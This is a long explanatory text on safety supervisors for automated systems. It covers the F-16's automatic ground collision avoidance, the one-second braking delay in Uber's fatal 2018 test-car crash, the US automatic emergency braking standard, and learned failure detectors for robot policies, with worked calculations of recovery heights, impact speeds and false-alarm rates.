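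The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the jet when a crash is imminent. It combines the aircraft's position, motion and performance with a digital map of the terrain, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow and compares it with the ground ahead. According to Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the system was tested, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear of the terrain.

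In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller and the roll and pull-up are the backup. The run-time assurance tutorial classifies Auto GCAS as a Simplex design that computes during flight whether the aircraft can still recover, instead of storing the set of recoverable states in advance.

A simplified calculation shows how much height the recovery needs. If the jet dives at an angle γ and a speed v, takes a time t to roll upright and then pulls n times the force of gravity, it loses approximately

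h = v × t × sin γ + (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, with one second to roll and a 5 g pull, the jet loses 125 metres during the roll and 210 during the pull-up, or 335 in total. In a 60-degree dive it loses about 970 metres, so acting at the last moment can still mean acting high above the ground. In two rescues of unconscious pilots in 2020, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (800 and 1,200 metres), as Popular Science reports.

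### Why it waits until the last moment

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project explains that the system does nothing unless it is clear both that the danger is real and that intervening would make things safer.

The jet's system ranks collision avoidance last among its priorities because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. If the system reacted two seconds earlier in the 30-degree dive, it would take over at 585 metres instead of 335, interrupting a normal attack in which the pilot meant to pull out at 500 metres. Repeated false alarms can also create a new danger by distracting or disorienting the pilot.

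A supervisor can wait to intervene without missing a danger, provided its prediction is accurate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first rescue, in 2014, came during a steep attack on a ground target, a fraction of a second before the jet would have crashed. Waiting leaves little margin for error. In the 30-degree dive, the jet loses 62 metres of height during a half-second delay.

The ranking also reverses the rule for a robot cell, where a missing signal should stop the machine. A needless stop delays a factory by a few minutes, but a needless 5 g pull could injure a pilot who isn't braced for it or send the jet into another aircraft in its formation. When the jet's data is doubtful, it is therefore better to do nothing, as long as a capable pilot is flying.

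For the same reason, the pilot can override Auto GCAS, although a safety supervisor's decision should normally be final. The designers trusted an alert pilot to recognise a mistaken recovery, and an unconscious pilot will not interfere. If a learned policy were flying the jet, neither assumption would be safe, because a faulty policy could cancel a necessary recovery.

### How many pilots it has saved

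The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in a talk and announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 (*Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*).

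Deciding what counts as a rescue takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, another fighter. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as rescues, but Lockheed Martin counted only one. In the 2016 incident, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the jet unaided. The Safety Center still counted it because the disoriented pilot would probably have descended too far without the warning.

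The F-16 count is probably more reliable, because Lockheed Martin can analyse recorded data from each activation, which it could not do for the F-22 incidents. Twelve rescues in about twelve years is about one a year, compared with 2.6 crashes a year between 1992 and 2004. The comparison is rough because fleet size and flying hours have changed since then, but the claimed number of rescues is not implausibly high.

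### What a proof and a field record each establish

The Dafny proof covers every sequence of messages to the modelled interceptor, including those no tester would think of. This is useful for catching faults that depend on rare timing, like the one that reset Mars Pathfinder. Such a fault could go unnoticed in Auto GCAS through a dozen successful rescues, but a model checker could find it in minutes if the model included the relevant tasks and locks. However, the Safe-ROS proofs do not show that the lidar is working, and they would remain valid even if it were covered.

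Each F-16 rescue tested the whole system at once, from satellite positioning and terrain map to autopilot and wings, in unplanned conditions. The record also gives evidence about whether pilots leave the system switched on, which no proof of the software could show.

A record of twelve rescues cannot establish a very low failure rate. Even if the system failed in one emergency out of ten, there would be a 28% chance of twelve rescues in a row. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 22%. A list of rescues also leaves out failures, which appear in the crash statistics instead. The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no crash of this type since the system's introduction, which supports the record, but Popular Science reports that only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system.

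Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.18%, or one in 560. That figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests. It also covers only whether a recovery works once it starts, so false alarms need separate tests. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), an evaluation of a NASA version for light aircraft, measures both protection and nuisance.

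Engineers can rerun a proof within minutes of changing the software, but a field record applies only to the version that produced it. The F-22's system has the same name as the F-16's, but it uses a fixed minimum altitude chosen by the pilot instead of following the terrain, so the F-16's rescues are little evidence of how well it works. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026). These aircraft roll and climb differently from an F-16, so the Navy will need its own flight tests to show that the predicted recovery matches the real one.

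## The Uber test-car crash of 2018: the cost of waiting to rule out a false alarm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car never braked hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, in case the alarm was false.

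The F-16's collision avoidance system can safely wait because it predicts the jet's path accurately. Uber's software was bad at predicting where a person would walk, so it detected the danger too late to safely wait another second.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

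| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
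| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; wait ends, alert sounds, car plans to slow gradually |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road. It based each prediction on the object's label and earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it assigned no destination to an unknown object. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

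Suppose a person is 5 metres to the left of a car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Half a second later they are 4.3 metres away. The two positions show that the person will reach the car's path in about three seconds. If the label changes in between and the software discards the first position, it has only the second, which doesn't show that the person is moving.

The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second) 1.2 seconds before impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (17.4 metres per second). It had begun slowing before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

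### Why Uber added the wait

Uber told the investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Press accounts quoted in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) add a commercial motive. Two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects, and a journalist reported that Uber was in a hurry to offer rides to paying passengers, who would dislike needless braking. The NTSB confirmed the concern about false alarms, but the evidence for the commercial motive comes from the press accounts.

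The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then delayed its response for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could take over during this second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

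If the danger remained after the wait, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

These rules almost ruled out hard braking for a real, stationary obstacle. A car that already has to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared to stop in time will have to brake much harder after driving on for another second. The software could brake hard only if the obstacle moved or the first estimate turned out to be wrong.

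The NTSB accepted that a brief wait may be reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to make mistakes. It objected to combining the wait with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

### What the second cost

An idealised calculation shows how a delay affects the speed at impact. A car travels at a speed v and would reach a person in a time t if it did not brake, so the person is v × t away. If the car brakes at a constant rate a, it hits the person at a speed of

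√(v² − 2 × a × v × t)

With v at 17.4 metres per second and a at 7 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1.2 s before the expected impact | 3.2 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 7.7 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 10.4 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 12.5 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 14.3 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 15.9 m/s |

A one-second wait therefore raises the impact speed from about 3 to about 16 metres per second. The first 0.2 seconds of the wait add 4.5 metres per second, and the last 0.2 seconds add only 1.6. Braking 1.25 seconds before the impact would have prevented it.

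Full braking from 1.2 seconds before the expected impact would also delay the car's arrival by about 0.8 seconds. Someone walking could cover more than a metre in that time and might get out of the car's path.

The real car would have hit the person faster than the calculation suggests, because it was going faster than 17.4 metres per second when the wait began. With the recorded speeds, the same braking leaves an impact speed of about 8 metres per second instead of 3. Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up matters even more. At that limit the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so the idealised car would hit the person at about 13 metres per second even with no wait.

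Removing the one-second wait alone would not have been enough, because the software had already taken 4.4 seconds after detecting Herzberg to recognise that she was in danger.

### The two backups that did not work

The Volvo came with its own safety supervisor, an automatic emergency braking system that had its own sensors and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. NTSB investigators learned that this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interpret each other's signals incorrectly, and because the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

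Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car's speed was at the upper end of the range for which Volvo designed its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, which makes the simulation more convincing.

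With the factory system off, Uber relied on the operator. The NTSB found that the operator was streaming a video on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The operator looked down 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had used two people in each car until late 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB also cited research showing that people monitor a machine less carefully the more reliable it is. A person who rarely has to intervene is a weak backup for a system that, like Uber's, gives no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

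### Alternatives to a fixed wait

Waiting removes false alarms that disappear quickly. Suppose a sensor scans ten times a second and half of the remaining false detections vanish with each scan. After 0.3 seconds one in eight remains, and after a full second only about one in 1,000. But no wait will remove a false alarm caused by a metal object that always reflects radar the way a parked car does.

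The car can brake gently while it checks whether the alarm is false. If the idealised car brakes at 2 metres per second squared during the one-second wait and then brakes fully, it hits the person at about 13 metres per second instead of 16, with roughly 30% less energy. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by only 2 metres per second. Gentle braking is most useful when the check is short, because it cannot make up for delaying full braking by a whole second.

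Better tracking can save more time, because software that keeps an object's earlier positions can predict a collision without knowing whether the object is a bicycle or a pedestrian. Starting four seconds before impact, Uber's car could have stopped in time by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is well within the range of ordinary driving.

A second sensor with different weaknesses can sometimes confirm a hazard faster than the first sensor can by repeating its measurement. A steel plate in the road reflects radar strongly, but a camera can show that it is flat. A camera is less reliable in the dark, where radar and lidar still work. In Tempe, Herzberg becomes visible in the forward video only about 2 seconds before impact, although lidar had detected an object more than 3 seconds earlier. If the software had required confirmation from the camera, and had recognised her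 as soon as she appeared, braking at about 5 metres per second squared would still have stopped the car in time.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber had shortened the wait in stages and then removed it. The software now braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and it could build up the braking four times as fast. In the idealised example, the faster build-up lowers the impact speed from 13 to about 7 metres per second.

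The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for the possibility of people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Each car again carried two people, and a camera triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

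Uber ran the crash data through its new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg. The engineers had set out to fix this case, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations.

Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased, but the evidence comes from speeds of up to 25 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour a car can stop in about 9 metres, compared with 22 metres at 17.4 metres per second (39 miles per hour), so the software can wait until an object is much closer before braking. The result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

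### When braking is the hazard

Uber's worry about false alarms was legitimate. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the speed the first car loses multiplied by the second driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a needless full stop from 17.4 metres per second shrinks the gap by 26 metres, so a driver 20 metres behind would hit the car.

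If the car instead cancels the full braking after one second, the gap shrinks by only 10.5 metres. One second of gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared shrinks it by 3 metres. Releasing the brakes as soon as the alarm proves false therefore helps a car in traffic, whereas a robot cell should stay stopped until someone resets it. Stopping completely in a traffic lane also creates other dangers, as the Cruise and Waymo cases show.

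Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end crashes followed needless braking, so they are only weak evidence that such braking caused crashes.

Production vehicles have the same problem. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes an NHTSA investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner trucks, which had drawn 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. That is about one complaint per 14,000 trucks, but many drivers never report these events, so the true rate could be much higher.

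### How the US rule tests for false braking

*Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out the standard NHTSA adopted in 2024 for automatic braking in new cars and other light vehicles. Most of its tests check whether a vehicle avoids a car or a pedestrian dummy, but two check for false activation. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the vehicle drives at 80 kilometres per hour in both. In one test it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test both with and without a driver pressing the brake.

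The vehicle fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (about 2.5 metres per second squared). A system could therefore pass if it braked gently for the plate while checking whether the plate was a hazard.

The two tests cover well-known causes of false alarms, but they take place in daylight on a clear, dry track with no bridges or overhead signs. They cannot measure how often a vehicle brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 kilometres, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 kilometres of driving without a single case.

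The pedestrian tests also leave out the conditions in Tempe. Herzberg crossed from the left, in the dark, in front of a car travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour. The standard includes crossings from the left only in daylight and only at car speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour.

The standard generally forbids manufacturers from providing a switch that turns the braking off. One exception applies when another system in the vehicle would interfere with the braking. It might cover a self-driving system like Uber's, whose radars conflicted with Volvo's.

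### The rule's status in late 2026

Carmakers sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. They called it "practically impossible with available technology" and objected in particular to the requirement to avoid other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2025). NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The case is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

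On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal, although the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA says that early tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

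New cars would still have automatic braking during the delay. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurance-industry safety institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the light vehicles they sell in the United States, under a voluntary agreement. The dispute is about how well the braking must work. As part of the proposal, NHTSA is asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

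## Learned failure detectors for robots: what the experiments show

The supervisors described so far check for conditions that an engineer specified in advance, such as a person coming within a certain distance or a heartbeat signal arriving late. A learned policy can also fail in ways that these conditions don't cover and that a light curtain or watchdog timer doesn't detect. For example, a robot may grip one layer of a folded towel instead of two, or keep moving towards a bowl after the spoon has slipped out of its gripper.

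A learned failure detector learns to recognise failures from examples. While the robot works, the detector scores how much the current camera images, joint readings or internal signals of the policy differ from those of successful runs. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, go back a step or ask for help.

Unlike failure detectors, guardrails such as the first stage of SafeGate judge a request or plan before the robot moves. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates planning-time safety from execution-time safety. A guardrail might rightly approve a request to carry a knife to the kitchen, and the robot could still drop the knife on the way.

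### What the score measures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful runs. Collecting failures takes a long time, and a robot can fail in more ways than anyone could stage. For example, when one policy had to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes dropped the nut, sometimes set it down tilted and sometimes never picked it up.

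In the most consistent version of FAIL-Detect, a neural network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known, bell-shaped distribution. It then converts each new observation in the same way, and the score is the squared distance of the result from the centre of the distribution. Unfamiliar observations usually end up much further from the centre than familiar ones.

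Sometimes each image looks normal but the sequence does not. If a surgical robot pulls on tissue that is stuck, every frame shows a gripper holding tissue, but the tissue doesn't move as it should. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a detector, FoMo-FD, that scores short sequences. It uses the last few images and the movements the policy has commanded. It learns from successful runs what the camera should show four steps later, and the score measures how poorly the actual image fits.

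*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the objects instead of scoring the whole image. Its network learns how points on the objects move during successful runs, given the task and the position of the arm and gripper. The gripper's position matters because an object the robot has failed to grasp lies still, just as it does before a normal grasp. Without the arm and gripper positions, RC-NF's accuracy on this failure fell from 0.93 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

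*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, general-purpose policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. A small network reads signals from the policy's last layer and estimates whether the run will fail. It learns from successful and failed runs labeled only by outcome. In some simulations, failing runs from different tasks produced similar internal signals, which suggests that one detector could work for tasks it was never trained on.

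### Conformal calibration, step by step

The score has no natural unit, so the designer needs a principled way to choose the threshold. Most of these detectors use conformal calibration. Huang and colleagues use a simple version:

1. Let the policy work until it has completed the task successfully N times.
2. Record the highest score in each of these runs.
3. Choose an acceptable share of false alarms, α, such as 5% of successful runs.
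4. Sort the N peak scores from lowest to highest and use number ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets round up.

With 19 successful runs and α at 5%, for example, the formula gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If the robot completes another run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is therefore one in 20, or 5%.

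This argument does not depend on how the neural network works or how its scores are distributed. The smallest α that N successful runs can support is 1 / (N + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many calibrations. One set of 19 runs may be unusually smooth, which makes the threshold too low. If the threshold is the highest of 19 peaks, the true false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%.

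FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a threshold that changes during the task. A score might normally rise when the gripper first touches a towel, and a fixed threshold high enough for that moment could be too high to catch failures during the rest of the run. Xu and colleagues use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment. They use the others to set the threshold's margin above this average, so that the scores in 95% of those runs stay below the threshold throughout.

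Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed detections, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee. The designer also chooses the limit, which can be high. *Foresight* (2026) uses 2% for two simulated benchmarks, 10% for a real robot and 20% for a third simulated benchmark. At 20%, one successful run in five could trigger an alarm.

### How many failures the detectors caught

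The best results come from Huang and colleagues, who tested FoMo-FD with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. A real robot pulled back tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube), and a simulated one picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. The tests included 320 failures of 20 types, of which the policy produced 90 by itself. The researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, freezing the camera image or holding the tissue in place.

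Using the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. When the researchers trained the detector four times from different random starting points, it detected an average of 93.4% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. The headline false-alarm rate of 2.5% is about half that average. A second camera viewed the whole workspace and had its own alarm threshold. If either camera can stop the robot and each has a false-alarm limit of 5%, the combined limit is 10%.

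Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on two Franka arms that had to fold a red towel in one task and, in another, set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. They also ran four simulated tasks, with up to 2,000 test runs for each condition. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A detector that always or never raises an alarm scores 50%.

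The best version for each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a factory would have to choose a version before seeing the results. The real-robot tests were also small, with 20 or 50 runs per condition. Under normal conditions the robot folded the towel successfully in 48 of 50 runs, so the detection rate there is based on only two failures.

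*SAFE* describes a test of whether a detector works on new tasks. A Franka arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a lid on a pot. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task and kept three tasks out of the training data. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%.

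On the new tasks, SAFE averaged about 78% in simulation, but no detector scored above 64% on the real robot. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A detector that scores 64% is not reliable enough for a supervisor that has to stop a machine, but it could help an operator decide which of several robots to watch.

In one simulated benchmark, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore score perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same elapsed time, before any had ended.

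### When conditions change

The conformal guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Suppose the peak scores in calibration ranged from 2 to 5, so the threshold is 5. If a towel of a different colour adds 3 to every score, a successful run that would normally peak at 3 reaches 6 and triggers a false alarm.

Xu and colleagues saw this on the real robot. In one test they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In another they gave the robot a green towel, although it had trained only on white and grey ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most detectors flagged most runs, and in some cases nearly every successful run set off an alarm. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it finished the task.

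New thresholds based on successful runs with the changed towel reduced the problem. But the designer has to know about the change in advance and collect those runs, which is practical for a planned new product but not for every object that might turn up in a home. The original thresholds still worked well, however, when the researchers raised a simulated camera by 10 centimetres during a run.

SAFE's thresholds also produced more false alarms than the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks, including the one on a real robot. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, which breaks the condition for guaranteeing that limit.

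Detectors can also miss failures when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) retested SAFE on a Franka arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. Averaged over nine threshold settings, SAFE scored 0.41 with the policy π0, while declaring every run a failure scored 0.73. With a related policy, π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75 and declaring every run a failure scored 0.77.

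F1 doesn't count successful runs that the detector correctly leaves alone, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores well when most runs fail, as they did here. Still, a score as low as 0.41 suggests that SAFE missed many failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues improved SAFE by adding runs with deliberate changes to the scene and the instructions to its training and calibration data, which raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81. This prepares the detector for changes that someone anticipated, and 0.54 is still below the score for constant alarms.

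### How soon the alarm comes

Zhou and colleagues report that RC-NF detects an anomaly within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. In one demonstration, a Franka arm was about to put a ball into an open drawer when the drawer closed. Without RC-NF, the arm carried on and failed. With it, the arm paused so that a person or a planning program could have the drawer opened first. In another demonstration, when the researchers moved the ball from the gripper to the table, the arm returned to its starting position and tried again.

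The main text gives no trial counts or false-alarm rates for the real arm. In a simulated benchmark, RC-NF had an average AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for FAIL-Detect. These figures are for individual moments before and after an anomaly, so they can't be compared with SAFE's figures for whole runs.

Three general-purpose AI models from 2025, which judged one image per second, averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. They did little better than guessing when the robot carried an object towards the wrong compartment. Newer models may recognise that mistake, but a model that reasons for several seconds is too slow to stop a moving arm in time.

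A slow model can be useful after the robot has paused. In the two-stage design that Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, a fast detector runs all the time, and a slower language model works out what to do after an alarm. Xu and colleagues describe the fast stage as an anomaly classifier based on language-model embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The drawer demonstration follows the same two-stage pattern.

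FoMo-FD took longer, detecting failures an average of 0.98 seconds after they began. An instrument moving at 2 centimetres per second travels about 2 centimetres in that time. The average excludes failures that the detector missed.

Some methods, such as STAC, are too slow to run on a real robot. At every step, STAC samples 256 possible movements from the policy and checks whether they agree with the policy's previous predictions. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the best version of FAIL-Detect. In their simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended.

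A short detection time can also be misleading, because a detector can appear fast by raising an alarm immediately in every run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore ranks detectors by speed only if they catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm in at least 40% of successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of each alarm with the time a person labelled as the start of the failure. Without such labels, a false alarm early in a run that later fails for another reason counts as an early detection.

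| Detector | Tests | Main result | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Two real tasks, 20 or 50 runs per condition; four simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy about 74% on real robot | Usually before a successful run would end |
| SAFE | 13 real tasks, 780 runs; simulations | ROC-AUC at most 64% on new real tasks | Often early in the run, in simulation |
| RC-NF | Simulated benchmark; real-arm demonstrations | AUC 0.93 in simulation | Within 100 ms |
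| FoMo-FD | Two real and two simulated tasks, 320 failures | 95.6% detected, 2.5% false alarms | 0.98 s on average |

### How many false halts an hour

Suppose a detector checks the robot 10 times a second and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Over the 36,000 checks in an hour, the robot would halt needlessly about 36 times. A two-minute task involves 1,200 checks, so if the checks are independent, the detector would interrupt about 70% of two-minute tasks that were going well.

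A false-alarm rate for the whole task is easier to interpret. If the rate is 5%, a robot that completes 30 two-minute tasks an hour halts needlessly 1.5 times an hour, or 12 times in an eight-hour shift.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector with FoMo-FD's detection and false-alarm rates monitors a robot that fails in 20 of 1,000 tasks. It would catch about 19 of the failures and raise about 25 false alarms in the 980 successful tasks, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If the robot failed in 500 of the 1,000 tasks, about 97% of the alarms would be real.

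Researchers need many failures to measure a detection rate, so test sets such as SAFE's contain equal numbers of failed and successful runs. A robot used in a factory would need to fail less often than that. As the policy improves, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false, so operators have less reason to take an alarm seriously.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A common way to avoid unnecessary halts is to stop the robot only after several consecutive alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses three in a row so that a single noisy image cannot stop the robot.

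If false alarms were independent and had a 0.1% chance of occurring at each check, the chance that three particular checks in a row would all be false alarms would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At 36,000 checks an hour, the robot would halt needlessly about once in 28,000 hours, which is more than three years of continuous operation. Waiting for the third alarm would delay a halt by only 0.2 seconds.

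Consecutive false alarms often have the same cause. Glare from a window may last several seconds, dust stays on a lens until somebody cleans it, and a loose cable may lose contact every time the arm reaches the same position. Checks that repeat the same faulty measurement are not separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the detector still produces 36 false alarms an hour, but each one has a 90% chance of being followed by another. They come in bursts of 10 on average, so there are 3.6 bursts an hour. The probability that a burst lasts at least three checks is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Waiting for three alarms therefore reduces false halts only from 3.6 an hour to 2.9. If the errors were independent, it would have almost eliminated them.

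The rule would have to require more than 20 alarms in a row to ignore two seconds of glare. The robot would then respond about two seconds late to a real failure, and the Uber crash showed how much harm even a one-second delay can do. A brief hazard could also end before the count is complete. If a hand passes close to the gripper for 0.2 seconds, the detector may have time for only two checks.

Conformal calibration on whole runs handles part of this problem. It counts a run with 20 consecutive false alarms as one interrupted run, so the checks within a run don't have to be independent. But if all the calibration runs took place on a cloudy morning, they contain no glare, so the threshold doesn't account for it. Designers can do more by fixing the cause, for example with a lens cover, a cable test or a second sensor that light affects differently.

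### Three million hours without a failure

The stop circuit of an industrial robot cell often needs performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing alone would take a very long time to show that a learned detector meets this limit.

Suppose a system has dangerous failures at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability that none occurs in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs enough hours without a failure to make this probability 5% or less:

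λ × T ≥ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

If λ is one in a million per hour, T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots could accumulate that in 125 days. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The hours would count only if the robots worked in realistic conditions, because running for years in an empty room provides no evidence that a robot's detector recognises a dropped knife.

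*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. If the developer retrains the policy every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots never accumulates 3 million hours on any one version.

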